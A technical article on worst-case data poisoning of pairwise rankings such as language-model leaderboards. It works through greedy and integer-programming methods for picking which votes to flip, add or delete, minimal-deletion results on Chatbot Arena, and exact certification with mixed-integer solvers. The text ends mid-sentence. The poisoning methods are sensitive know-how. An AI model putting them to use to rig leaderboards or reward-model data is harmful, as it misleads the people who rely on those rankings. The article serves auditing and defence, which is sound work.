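# Computing worst-case data poisoning of rankings and other discrete learning problems with distributionally robust optimisation

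## Rankings from pairwise votes, and what it means to poison them

A ranking from pairwise comparisons orders items using many separate judgements, each recording only that one item beat another. The judgements can come from voters who prefer one candidate to another, from tennis matches, or from crowd workers who pick the better of two advertisements. People find it easier to compare two films than to put twenty in order. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, cite an estimate that most people can rank only five to nine alternatives at a time. Pairwise comparisons also suit patchy data, where some pairs have hundreds of votes and others none.

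Comparisons of language models have become a prominent source of such votes. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called LMArena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The operators turn the votes into a leaderboard. One public release contains 57,477 votes on 64 models. Developers also fit the same kind of statistical model to preference votes when they build reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training.

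People have an incentive to manipulate rankings of this sort. *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) describes sellers who create fake accounts and fake reviews to promote their products. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) finds that language-model leaderboards, which can affect users' choice of model, publicity and funding, are also open to manipulation. Someone who can alter a limited number of votes can alter the result, and those who publish or rely on the ranking want to know by how much. Computing or at least bounding this effect is an optimisation problem, made harder because votes come in whole numbers.

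### From votes to scores

Least-squares ranking gives each item a number, its score, and sorts the items by score. It chooses the scores so that their differences fit the votes as closely as possible. Write w_ij for the number of votes that item i beats item j, and θ_i for the score of item i. A vote that i beats j has the residual

r_ij = 1 − θ_i + θ_j,

which is zero when i's score is exactly one point above j's and grows as j's score rises towards i's and past it. The loss is the sum, over all ordered pairs, of vote count times squared residual:

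L(θ, w) = Σ w_ij · r_ij².

The ranker picks the scores that minimise L. Some papers multiply the sum by a constant, which does not affect the best scores. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the residuals, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

In a small example, three items A, B and C are compared in thirty votes, ten on each pair. A beat B in six votes, B beat C in eight, and A beat C in nine. For each pair alone, the best score difference is wins minus losses, divided by votes, which gives 0.2 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.8 for A over C. Since 0.2 and 0.6 add up to 0.8, one set of scores achieves all three differences. The scores are about 0.33 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.47 for C, and their loss is 19.6.

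All of that 19.6 comes from voters who disagreed with one another about the same pair. Loss can also come from cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, once each, the best fit gives all three the same score, and every residual is 1. Jiang and colleagues, who introduced the method, measure the misfit due to cycles and report it with the ranking as a "certificate of reliability". When it is large, the data have no sensible overall order. They also warn that cycles need not be errors. Majorities of honest voters can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A (the Condorcet paradox), so a large loss is not by itself a sign of tampering.

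The method is convenient because its scores come from a linear least-squares problem, which computers solve quickly even for many items. Kemeny's method instead looks for the order that contradicts the fewest votes, which is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. *Evaluating Visual Properties via Robust HodgeRank* (2014) calls least-squares ranking HodgeRank, now a common name, and lists it beside several rivals. The most important rival is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that i beats j is 1/(1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j)) and the ranker picks the scores θ that make the recorded votes most probable. Language-model leaderboards mostly use Bradley–Terry, so much of the recent evidence on fragile rankings concerns a close relative of least-squares ranking. That evidence suggests what can happen to least-squares rankings but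 does not measure how fragile they are.

### Tampering as a change in vote counts

Data poisoning means changing training data so that the procedure trained on it gives a worse or different result. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes it as inserting or modifying training samples, and distinguishes it from evasion, in which an attacker leaves the trained model alone and modifies the inputs it receives in use. A spam filter faces both dangers. A ranking faces only the first, because it has no test phase: the ranker fits the scores, sorts them and publishes the list, and no new input ever arrives for an attacker to doctor. That leaves the votes. (A reward model trained on the same votes does go on to receive new inputs, but by then the ranking step is over.)

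A tamperer can do three things to a set of votes: add one, delete one, or flip one so that the loser becomes the winner. These look like different operations, and a flip looks like a change to a label where the others change the size of the data. The difference disappears once the analyst lists every ordered pair of items, with "A beats B" and "B beats A" on separate lines, and writes a count beside each. For n items the list has N = n(n − 1) lines. In the example it has six:

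| Ordered pair | Untampered count | After adding "C beats A" | After deleting "B beats C" | After flipping "A beats B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| B beats A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| A beats C | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C beats A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B beats C | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| C beats B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Flipping a vote removes it from one line and adds it to another. Pairs with no votes also belong on the list, because a tamperer could invent the first vote on any of them. If a fourth item D joined and nobody had compared it with the others yet, the list would gain six lines with a count of zero, which would add nothing to the loss.

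Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, do the same for Bradley–Terry leaderboards. They give every vote a weight, which they change from one to zero to delete the vote and from zero to one to add it. They treat a flip as a simultaneous deletion and addition.

Tampering therefore changes only one list of whole numbers, the vote counts, from w0 to w. With the scores held fixed, the loss L is a sum of these counts, each weighted by its squared residual. In the example, one more vote that C beats A adds 1.8², or 3.24, to the loss, while one more vote that A beats C adds 0.04. Flipping a vote from "A beats C" to "C beats A" therefore adds 3.2.

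Counts leave out who cast each vote and when. If an operator protects the ranking by allowing each account only one vote per pair, w cannot represent that limit, so a worst case computed from counts alone may be worse than anything a real tamperer could do.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

Suppose the tamperer in the example may flip two of the thirty votes. Which two are the worst?

If harm is measured by the ranker's training loss, the most harmful two votes to flip are two of A's wins over C. Each flip adds 3.2, so the loss at the original scores rises from 19.6 to 26.0. But when the ranker fits new scores to the tampered votes, the order is still A, B, C. Flipping two of A's wins over B instead adds only 1.6 in total, a quarter as much, yet it puts B first after the refit. Flipping the wins over C also gives the higher loss after the refit, about 24.9 compared with 20.1.

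An analyst may instead care about the largest change in the ranking as a whole. This is usually measured with Kendall tau, which is the number of pairs of items that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Tau can also miss changes that matter to people. If the top two of 64 models swap places, only one of 2,016 pairs is reversed, and tau falls from 1 to 0.999. *Ranking Abuse via Strategic Pairwise Data Perturbations* (Yao, Zheng and Long, 2026) reports that on election data, a limited number of strategic voters can significantly alter the whole ranking once the budget for tampering exceeds a small amount.

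In the remaining sense, poisoning a ranking means finding the fewest changes that displace the top item, so the amount of tampering is the answer instead of a given. In the example, it is two flips. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that deleting two of the 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to swap two versions of GPT-4 at the top. Both votes were losses by one of those versions to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and such upsets have very large residuals. The votes that contribute most to the loss therefore sometimes also determine which model leads, although the small example shows that this is not guaranteed.

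Huang and colleagues could not try every subset of votes, so they used an approximation to pick promising ones, then deleted those votes and refitted the model to check. Refitting confirms each success, but the number of deletions is only an upper bound on the true minimum. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a similar approximation on the same release and needed five deletions, or three flips. Unless the two groups treated tied votes differently, five deletions was not the minimum, and the two that Huang and colleagues found may not be either.

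The main reason to compute the largest loss, even though the three meanings can differ widely, is convenience. The loss changes smoothly as counts and scores change, whereas a ranking stays the same and then changes abruptly. Kendall tau has the same problem, so Oyarhoseini and colleagues had to replace it with a smooth approximation before they could work out which votes mattered most.

### Who needs the answer

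An auditor wants to know whether a ranking is fragile before people act on it, and Huang and colleagues urge checking this before anyone publishes results. An approximate search can be enough, because finding one small, verified change to the data that displaces the leader proves the ranking is fragile. Finding no such change is much weaker evidence that the ranking is robust, because a better search might have found one.

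On MT-bench, a set of 80 written questions with expert judges, changing the top model required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%, compared with 0.003% on Chatbot Arena. Huang and colleagues think the expert judges and careful questions are the likely reason for the difference. They may be right, but MT-bench also has only six models, and their scores may just be further apart.

A defender needs a guarantee, which is harder to obtain than an example of failure. Agarwal and colleagues asked when the true Bradley–Terry scores can still be recovered after an adversary has added, deleted or changed comparisons. They proved that, with unlimited honest votes on each compared pair, the scores are recoverable exactly when, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, most of the compared pairs that span the two groups are untampered. If the compared pairs are chosen at random, the limit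 on tampering is about a quarter of the pairs involving any one item. These results establish when the true scores can be recovered, but not how much harm an adversary with a given budget (the limit on how much of the data they may change) can do to a particular ranking. To find that, the analyst has to solve for the worst case.

### The kinds of problem involved

A tamperer can only add whole votes, so choosing the worst vote counts is an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such problems can be very hard to solve, because the number of combinations grows rapidly with the size of the problem and there is no smooth slope to follow from one combination to the next.

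A relaxation makes a problem easier to solve by loosening its constraints, for instance by allowing fractions of votes. Every attack that uses whole votes is still allowed, so the relaxed worst case is at least as bad as the real one. This gives an upper bound on the harm, though the attack that reaches it may be impossible to carry out.

A bi-level problem is an optimisation problem with another optimisation problem among its constraints. Poisoning is bi-level because the ranker chooses the scores that best fit the votes, and the tamperer has to account for that choice when choosing the votes.

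Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the decision that does best against the worst probability distribution in a given set, called the ambiguity set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) places DRO between two older approaches. Stochastic programming assumes one known distribution and optimises the average result, while robust optimisation ignores probabilities and guards against the worst outcome.

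Ke Ma and colleagues brought DRO to the poisoning of pairwise rankings in 2021. They divide the vote counts by the total number of votes to get frequencies, which form a probability distribution over the ordered pairs. They then consider every distribution within a given distance of the observed one, rather than every whole-number change within the tamperer's budget. This distance, the radius, replaces the budget. Frequencies need not correspond to whole votes, so the integer restriction no longer applies. Most people use DRO to find a decision that holds up under the worst distribution, but here the analyst wants the worst distribution itself, which must still be converted back into votes.

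## Writing the worst case as an integer programme

Ke Ma and colleagues describe what the tamperer may do with three conditions on the vote counts. As before, the untampered counts are w0 and the tampered ones are w, all of them whole numbers of zero or more. A cap b limits the total change:

Σ |w_ij − w0_ij| ≤ b.

A cap l limits the change on any single line of the list:

|w_ij − w0_ij| ≤ l for every ordered pair.

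Both caps are there because a tamperer who hopes to go unnoticed should not change the overall number of votes, or the count for any one pair, too drastically. The paper also requires that l exceed neither b nor the largest original count. Adding or deleting a vote uses one unit of b. A flip uses two because it changes two lines, so a budget of ten allows ten additions or five flips.

The remaining condition concerns cost. Changing w0 into w costs the tamperer some amount s(w, w0), and the paper allows only those counts that make this cost as small as possible. Read literally, that leaves the tamperer with nothing to do. If the cost is a distance, it is zero when w equals w0 and positive everywhere else, so the only permitted counts are the untampered ones. (The formula printed for the full set of permitted counts omits the condition, because it intersects the set defined by the caps with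 itself. This is presumably a misprint.)

Minimising the cost makes sense only among options that achieve some goal. In *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2022) fix the scores the tamperer wants, then look for the counts closest to the originals among those that produce these scores. The 2021 paper does not use the cost condition later on, because the set of nearby distributions replaces it. What follows uses only b and l.

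### The dynamic and static problems

In the dynamic problem, the tamperer knows the votes, the ranking method and the scores θ̂ that the ranker fitted to the original votes. The tamperer then chooses the counts that make the ranker's loss at those scores as large as possible:

maximise L(θ̂, w) over the permitted w, where θ̂ minimises L(θ, w0).

In the static problem, the tamperer does not know the scores. The two sides choose without seeing each other's choice, which gives a min-max problem:

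minimise over θ the maximum over the permitted w of L(θ, w).

In both cases the ranker fits new scores to the votes the tamperer has altered, and these scores determine the published ranking.

The mathematical difference between the two problems is that the dynamic problem holds the scores at their original values while the tamperer chooses, whereas in the static problem the ranker sets them to limit the damage. The 2021 paper instead presents the difference as one of knowledge, with a "white-box" tamperer in the dynamic problem and a "gray-box" one in the static problem. But a tamperer who has the votes and knows the method can compute the scores, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge in 2022.

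The paper calls the dynamic problem bi-level, but its inner problem fits scores to w0, which the tamperer cannot influence. An analyst can therefore solve the inner problem once and treat θ̂ as a constant, which leaves an ordinary one-level problem. In a properly bi-level version, the scores would depend on w.

### Why whole numbers are not the main difficulty

Ma and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement that the counts be whole numbers and to the nonlinear set of permitted counts. They add that integer linear programming is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. This is true of integer programmes in general, but many kinds are easy to solve. For example, assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost is an integer programme that standard algorithms solve quickly.

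The dynamic problem, under the caps alone, is one of the easy kinds. With the scores fixed, every squared residual r̂_ij² is a known constant, and the loss is linear in the counts:

L(θ̂, w) = L(θ̂, w0) + Σ (w_ij − w0_ij) · r̂_ij².

Deleting a vote never raises the loss, because squares are not negative. The best plan is therefore to sort the lines by squared residual and add l votes to each in turn, starting with the largest, until the budget runs out. No other plan can do better, because moving an added vote to a line with a larger squared residual and fewer than l added votes never lowers the loss.

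This greedy rule always gives whole numbers because b and l are whole numbers. Allowing fractions of votes would not raise the maximum. For 64 models the list has 4,032 lines, and sorting it takes a fraction of a second.

The rule changes only slightly if the total number of votes must stay the same. The tamperer then pays for each addition with a deletion, and takes the deleted votes from the lines with the smallest squared residuals. If only flips are possible, turning a vote that i beats j into a vote that j beats i changes the loss by

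(1 + d)² − (1 − d)² = 4d, where d = θ̂_i − θ̂_j.

The flips therefore go to the pair with the widest gap in scores, until that pair has no more votes to flip or reaches its cap.

The static problem is also manageable. For any fixed counts, the loss is a weighted sum of squares, so it is convex in the scores. The worst-case loss is the maximum of these convex functions, so it is convex too, and any local minimum is a global one. A standard algorithm can therefore search for the best scores, using the greedy rule to find the worst counts at each step.

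The requirement that votes be whole numbers matters a little more here. At the best scores, several tampering plans are often tied for worst. The saddle point, where neither side gains by changing its choice alone, may need a mixture of these plans, which can contain fractions of votes.

If fractions are allowed, a standard minimax theorem allows the minimum and maximum to be swapped, because the loss is convex in the scores and linear in the counts. The static problem then has the same answer as the problem of choosing the counts that make the loss largest *after* the ranker has refitted. So retraining alone does not make the problem hard either. The refitted loss is concave because it is a minimum of functions that are linear in w, and maximising a concave function under linear constraints is routine.

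### The hard problem: retraining and a new ranking

The problem becomes hard when the ranker retrains and the analyst measures harm by the new ranking. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives one equation for each item i:

Σ_j (w_ij + w_ji)(θ_i − θ_j) = Σ_j (w_ij − w_ji).

The right-hand side is the item's wins minus its losses. The left-hand side adds up its score leads over the other items, each multiplied by the number of votes on that pair. In matrix form the equations are K(w)θ = v(w), and the retrained scores are

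θ̂(w) = K(w)† v(w).

Here v(w) lists each item's wins minus losses. K(w) is the weighted graph Laplacian, a table with each item's total number of votes on the diagonal and minus the number of votes between each pair of items elsewhere. The dagger marks the pseudo-inverse. Only score differences matter, so the pseudo-inverse gives the scores that add up to zero, provided that votes connect all the items. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) gives the same solution. According to Jiang and colleagues, computing it once takes on the order of n³ operations for n items. An analyst can therefore test any one tampering plan quickly, but searching through the plans is difficult.

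The counts appear on both sides of the equations, and on the left they multiply the unknown scores. With three items, solving the equations shows what this does. A ranks above B exactly when

(w_AB − w_BA) + 2 · (w_AC · w_CB − w_CA · w_BC) / (w_AC + w_CA + w_BC + w_CB) > 0.

The first bracket is the direct evidence from votes between A and B. The other term is the indirect evidence through C. "A beats C" and "C beats B" together favour A, while "B beats C" and "C beats A" together favour B. This term divides products of counts by a sum of counts, so it is not linear.

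It is not convex either. Suppose B has beaten A by five votes to four in each of two datasets. In the first, A has also beaten C four times, and nobody has compared B with C. In the second, C has beaten B four times, and nobody has compared A with C. The formula gives −1 for both, so B ranks above A in each. Halfway between the two datasets, A has beaten C twice and C has beaten B twice. The formula then gives +1, so A ranks above B. The counts that rank B above A therefore do not form a convex set. A search that improves its plan in small steps can get stuck, because the plans between two successful ones may fail.

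Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, study the same difficulty in linear regression. They ask how few records can be removed so that, after retraining, a chosen coefficient becomes zero, where its sign can change. Least-squares ranking is a case of this problem if each vote is a record and the coefficient is the leader's lead over one challenger. They allow fractions of records to be removed, but the problem is still non-convex.

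They also note that in some optimal solution, the number of partly removed records is at most one more than the number of coefficients. For a least-squares ranking of the 64 models in the Chatbot Arena release, this would mean at most 64 partly removed votes out of 57,477. Rounding them could still change the result, but the main obstacle is the product of counts and scores.

One way to remove the product is to fix the scores in advance, which makes the equations above linear in the counts. Moitra and Rohatgi use this to turn the search into a linear programme for any fixed set of coefficients. Ma and colleagues (2022) use the same property to find the counts nearest to the original ones that yield a chosen set of scores. When the attacker knows everything, they choose those scores by rearranging the original ones so that the favoured item gets the highest. This can require more tampering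 than necessary, because many other sets of scores would also put that item first. They do not limit the number of changes the attacker can make, and they name the limited-budget case as an open question.

An item loses first place exactly when some other item passes it, so the analyst need only solve one problem for each challenger and take the smallest answer. Huang and colleagues use a similar reduction for Bradley–Terry rankings. To test whether deletions can change the set of top k models, they look for a model inside the set and one outside it whose order the deletions can reverse.

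### A worked example

This example has three items and ten votes on each pair, with vote counts slightly different from those in the previous section's example. A beats B by 8 to 2, B beats C by 7 to 3, and A beats C by 9 to 1. The fitted scores are 0.467 for A, −0.067 for B and −0.400 for C, and the loss is 18.5.

Because every pair has the same number of votes, the ranking is easy to work out by hand. Jiang and colleagues show that in this case least-squares ranking gives the same order as the Borda count, which here just counts each item's wins. A has 17 wins, B has 9 and C has 4. Flipping votes still leaves ten on each pair, so counting wins also gives the ranking after tampering.

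Flipping a vote from "A beats B" to "B beats A" takes a win from A and gives it to B, which cuts A's eight-win lead by two. Four flips produce a tie at 13 wins each, and a fifth puts B first.

A tamperer who maximises the loss at the original scores chooses different flips. The gap in scores is 0.867 between A and C, 0.533 between A and B, and 0.333 between B and C. By the 4d rule, a flip on these pairs adds 3.47, 2.13 and 1.33 to the loss respectively. The tamperer therefore flips A's wins over C until all nine are used up. After five flips, A still leads with 12 wins to 9 each for B and C. A loses the lead to C only at the seventh flip.

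| Votes flipped | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Leader | Loss at original scores | Loss after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.467 | −0.067 | −0.400 | A | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Five from A to B | 0.133 | 0.267 | −0.400 | B | 29.2 | 22.5 |
| Five from A to C | 0.133 | −0.067 | −0.067 | A | 35.9 | 29.2 |
| Six from A to C | 0.067 | −0.067 | 0.000 | A | 39.3 | 29.7 |
| Seven from A to C | 0.000 | −0.067 | 0.067 | C | 42.8 | 29.7 |

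The example is small enough to check every case. If we treat votes on the same line as interchangeable, there are 103 ways to flip four votes or fewer, including flipping none, and no item overtakes A in any of them. There are 60 ways to flip exactly five, and three of these put B first. One flips five votes between A and B. The other two flip four votes between A and B and one other vote, either from "A beats C" to "C beats A" or from "C beats B" to "B beats C". The minimum is therefore five flips, but a tamperer limited to five who maximises the loss would choose none of these three ways.

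The static problem does no better with five flips. In its solution, the tamperer flips five votes from A to C and the ranker chooses the scores 0.133, −0.067 and −0.067, with A still first. With six flips, the tamperer moves five and a half votes from A to C and half a vote from A to B at the saddle point. The refitted loss is then 29.80, compared with 29.73 for the best plan in whole votes. Requiring whole votes therefore changes the loss by less than 0.1 in this example, but the choice of harm measure determines whether A stays first.

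The gap remains if the tamperer may add and delete votes freely within the caps b and l. Suppose b is 10, which is enough for five flips, and l is 9, the largest value the 2021 paper allows here. The greedy rule adds nine votes that C beats A and one that B beats A. This raises the loss at the original scores from 18.5 to 52.2, but A is still first after refitting. Adding nine votes that B beats A, one fewer change than b allows, would have put B first. No combination of eight additions and deletions can displace A.

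The refitted loss has an even plainer defect as a measure of damage to a ranking. Reversing all thirty votes would turn the ranking upside down but leave the refitted loss at 18.5. Flips can raise the refitted loss to at most 30, which happens when all three items tie with ten wins each. Maximising it therefore drives the scores together. This can scramble a ranking whose items end up close to one another, but it is not directed at any particular change in the order.

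The example also shows that fixing the scores in advance can force the tamperer to change more votes than necessary. If A and B must exchange their original scores, as in the 2022 approach, B needs 17 wins and A must drop to 9. Using only flips, the tamperer must change eight votes, three more than are needed to put B first.

### Which versions are known to be hard

The shortcut in the example works for any number of items, as long as every pair has the same number of votes and the tamperer only flips votes. *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions* (Döring and Peters, 2024) gives a fast exact method for finding the fewest flips that unseat a Borda winner. For each challenger, the method first flips votes that the leader won against that challenger, because each of these flips closes the gap by two. If those run out, it flips votes that the leader won against other items or that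 the challenger lost to them, each of which closes the gap by one. The answer is the smallest total for any challenger. In the example, the gap of 8 between A and B needs five flips, and the gap of 13 between A and C needs seven.

Putting a chosen item first is more complicated, because taking wins from the leader may lift a third item above the chosen one. Döring and Peters solve this too in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They treat votes as a flow through a network, in which each pair has a fixed supply of votes to share between its two items. They then find the flow that moves the fewest votes while leaving no item with more wins than the chosen one. Such network problems have whole-number solutions whenever their supplies and capacities are whole numbers, so the integer restriction again causes no difficulty.

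At least when every pair has the same number of votes and the tamperer can only flip votes, the result for Borda is an exception to the 2022 claim by Ma and colleagues that putting a chosen item first always leads to an NP-complete integer problem. The voting rule also matters. Döring and Peters prove that putting a chosen item first is NP-complete for two other rules, Split Cycle and the weighted Uncovered Set.

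Real comparison data rarely have equal totals, and with unequal totals the problem can become hard even for a simple rule. In *On the Computational Hardness of Manipulating Pairwise Voting Rules*, Vaish, Misra and colleagues (2016) study pairwise Borda, which adds up an item's win *rates* against the others instead of its wins. They consider one dishonest voter who knows everyone else's votes, wants a particular item to win, and may cast at most one vote on each pair from an allowed list.

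They show that the problem's difficulty depends on which pairs the voter may compare and what the operator demands of the answers. The problem is easy if no item appears in more than two of the allowed pairs, or if the allowed pairs form a tree, a network with no loops. It is also easy if the voter must answer every allowed pair and must not create a cycle. If the voter may compare all pairs and the operator imposes only one of these two demands, or neither, the problem is NP-complete. If the operator allows only some of the pairs and lets the voter skip any of them, the problem can be NP-complete with as few as twelve other voters.

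The proof relies on votes changing the win rate by unequal amounts. Suppose i has beaten j once and lost to j twice, so its win rate is 1/3. One more vote for i raises the rate to 1/2, a gain of 1/6, while one more vote for j lowers it to 1/4, a loss of only 1/12. If the score were a plain count of wins, every vote would be worth the same. The unequal changes let Vaish and colleagues encode an NP-complete question about sports leagues, namely whether a team can still finish first when results earn uneven numbers of points. When the voter must answer every pair but may create cycles, they need some pairs with three existing votes and others with five. Least-squares ranking also divides by vote totals, as the three-item formula shows, so it may well be hard for a similar reason.

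They find an odder pattern for Copeland's rule, which gives an item one point for each opponent it beats by a majority and a fixed value between zero and one for each tie. If a tie is worth zero or one, the dishonest voter's problem is easy under every condition they consider. If it is worth half a point, the problem is easy unless the voter must answer every pair and may create cycles. For any other value, the problem is NP-complete under most of the conditions that make pairwise Borda hard. A small change to a scoring rule can therefore decide whether an efficient method exists, and results for one rule do not carry over to another. Vaish and colleagues list HodgeRank, the least-squares method, among the rules still to be studied.

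They also prove that, with at least two voters and at least three items, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting under any pairwise rule that lets each item win for some set of votes. Least-squares ranking with a tie-breaking rule is one example. Theorems of this kind rule out complete immunity to misreporting, but researchers have long hoped that voting rules might still be protected if a profitable misreport is hard to compute.

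The hardness of the regression problem depends on the number of coefficients. Moitra and Rohatgi give an exact algorithm for the version with fractional removals, which runs in polynomial time when this number is fixed. For m records and d coefficients, the running time grows as m raised to a power of order d³. They also prove that no algorithm can have an exponent that grows more slowly than d, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic problems need exponential time. Their proof uses general regression data, but votes have a much more restricted form, with one +1 and one −1 in each record, so it does not establish that rankings are equally hard.

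If a problem is NP-complete, no algorithm solves *every* instance in polynomial time unless P equals NP, but this does not determine how long one particular dataset will take. Walsh (2011) points out in *Where Are the Hard Manipulation Problems?* that manipulating an election may often be easy in practice, even when it is hard in the worst case. The proof for pairwise Borda uses instances with dummy items and carefully chosen vote totals, and a real leaderboard may look nothing like them. A tamperer also needs only a plan that works, not a proof that it is optimal. An operator therefore cannot cite a hardness theorem as evidence that a ranking is safe.

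An auditor needs a lower bound on the number of changes to rule out every plan within a budget, and simple heuristics do not supply one. In one regression on Boston house prices, a greedy method removed 90% of the records before it overturned a conclusion, but Moitra and Rohatgi found a set of 27% whose removal was enough. They also certified that at least 8% had to be removed.

Bounds like these can be useful even when the exact answer is too hard to compute. For 116 of 156 regressions on pairs of features from the same data, the upper and lower bounds were within a factor of two of each other. But the methods were too slow for all 13 features, and a ranking of 64 models has 63 free scores. An auditor with a larger ranking can use mixed-integer solvers, which search for a better plan and tighten the bound at the same time.

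## Solving the discrete problem exactly, and when that stops being possible

A mixed-integer solver finds the worst case by branch and bound. It first solves the relaxation that allows fractions of votes, which gives an upper bound on the harm. If the solution changes half a vote on some line, the solver splits the problem into plans that change no votes on that line and plans that change at least one, then bounds each part separately. It drops any part whose bound is no higher than the harm from the most harmful whole-vote plan found so far. For products of unknowns, such as counts times scores, the solver similarly replaces each product with linear limits that hold over a range of values, then splits the range to tighten the limits. The search ends when no remaining part could contain a more harmful plan than the one already found. Each split adds to the number of parts, so even a problem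 that looks small can take too long.

### Tampering, training and testing in one programme

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues apply such a solver to the full poisoning problem, including retraining, in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026). They describe their method as the first for gradient-trained models that is both sound and complete. A sound method gives only true guarantees of robustness, and a complete one can prove every guarantee that holds. An earlier framework from the same group, *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), is sound but incomplete. At each training step, it computes a range for each model parameter that contains every value the poisoning could produce. The true range may be much narrower, so the method can fail to certify a robust model.

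Take a model that sorts records into two classes, 0 and 1, and a tamperer who may flip up to b training labels. For each record i, the programme has a variable s_i that equals one if the tamperer changes the record and zero otherwise. The budget is then Σ s_i ≤ b, and the tampered label ỹ_i must satisfy

y_i(1 − s_i) ≤ ỹ_i ≤ y_i(1 − s_i) + s_i.

If s_i is zero, both limits equal the original label y_i. If s_i is one, the limits are 0 and 1, so the label can change. Similar inequalities describe a tamperer who shifts a record's features by a limited amount or replaces the whole record.

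The next constraints describe training. The model learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters θ a short way in the direction that lowers the loss on a batch of records:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − (α / |B_t|) · Σ g_{i,t}, summed over the records i in B_t.

Here B_t is the batch at step t, α sets the step size, and g_{i,t} is the gradient of record i's loss. Ordinary training evaluates these equations in order, but the programme treats them all as constraints, so the solver must choose the parameters after each step together with the tampering. The gradients depend on both the tampered records and the previous parameters, so the constraints can multiply unknowns by one another, which makes the problem a mixed-integer quadratically constrained programme.

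The classifiers use the hinge loss, which is zero for any record that the model classifies correctly by a wide enough margin. Each time a record appears in a batch, a binary variable h marks whether its loss is above zero, because only records with positive loss affect the parameters. The printed gradient, −2ỹh, is presumably a misprint for −(2ỹ − 1)h. Other binary variables hold the model's predictions for the test records, and the objective counts the wrong predictions.

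Solving this programme to completion gives the worst permitted attack and a proof that none is worse. The proof covers only one random seed, because the programme fixes the starting parameters and the order of the records. Least-squares ranking avoids this limitation because its best scores do not depend on a starting point. An analyst could replace all the gradient steps with the equations K(w)θ = v(w) from the previous section. Votes on the same line are also interchangeable, so the Chatbot Arena release would need 4,032 whole-number variables, one for each line, instead of 57,477 yes-or-no variables. But the programme would still have 63 free scores, whereas the largest model that Sosnin and colleagues tested has about ten parameters.

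### How far the exact method gets

All the tested models are linear, and the datasets are small. Gurobi, a commercial solver, had one hour and eight processor threads for each problem.

The smallest problem uses 80 training records from the Iris data on flowers, which the model sees four times in batches of 20, for a total of 16 gradient steps. The basic encoding has about 500 yes-or-no variables. The tamperer may replace eight records with arbitrary points. Sosnin and colleagues used this problem to test ways to improve the solver's results. Each yes-or-no variable requires limits on the quantity it controls, and loose limits weaken the upper bound. Computing good limits separately for each test record would mean solving two hard problems per record, so they solved two in total, for one imaginary record that could lie anywhere in a region containing all the test records. This made the upper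 bound fall faster but hardly helped to find attacks. To find attacks, they added a local search that swaps a few tampered records for clean ones, retrains the model and passes any improvement to the solver.

On Halfmoons, a synthetic dataset with 100 training records, the solver proved its attacks optimal for up to five label flips but ran out of time with six or more. This is only slightly better than trying every combination of flips. There are about four million ways to flip at most four of the 100 labels, and the local search can solve problems of about that size exactly by retraining on every combination. Allowing a fifth flip adds another 75 million combinations.

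The solver handled a much larger budget on a regression problem. The data describe 320 diabetes patients, and the tamperer may move 50 of the labels by up to 0.5 each to keep the training loss high. The optimal attack made the loss oscillate instead of settling. This problem is probably easier because the features stay fixed and the loss is squared error. That makes each gradient step linear in the labels and parameters, and the programme needs no hinge switches.

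### What a solver provides when it stops early

Every attack the solver finds is one the tamperer could carry out, and the solver's upper bound is valid at every stage of the search. The true worst case therefore lies between the damage from the best attack found so far and the upper bound. Suppose the best attack so far causes 9 errors on 40 test records and the upper bound is 14.6. The number of errors must be whole, so the worst case is between 9 and 14 errors. The model therefore gets at least 26 of the 40 records (65%) right, whatever the tamperer does within the budget.

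The nine errors found by the search are enough for an auditor to prove that a model is fragile, but a defender needs the upper bound of 14. A wide gap between the two numbers may mean that the search missed better attacks, that the bound is loose, or both.

Bounds from unfinished runs can still be the best available. In all of these experiments, the earlier incomplete methods could guarantee only 0% accuracy. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to using smaller datasets than earlier work did, which gives each record more weight. Their programme starts from limits computed the same way, so its bound is never weaker than the one from those methods.

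### Removing the fewest records

Economists use the removal problem from the previous section to check whether deleting a few records would reverse a study's conclusion, usually the sign of one regression coefficient. The unknown is now the smallest number of deletions that reverses the sign, so the roles of the bounds are reversed. Any set of records whose deletion reverses the sign gives an upper bound on that number, and a certificate gives a lower bound.

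Trying every set is hopeless. With one second for each refit, checking all the ways to remove 16 of 16,500 records would take more than 10^46 years, according to Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*. Many audits therefore use the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation (AMIP), which estimates the effect of removing each record alone and picks the records with the largest effects. For a least-squares ranking, deleting one vote that i beats j lowers A's lead over B by approximately

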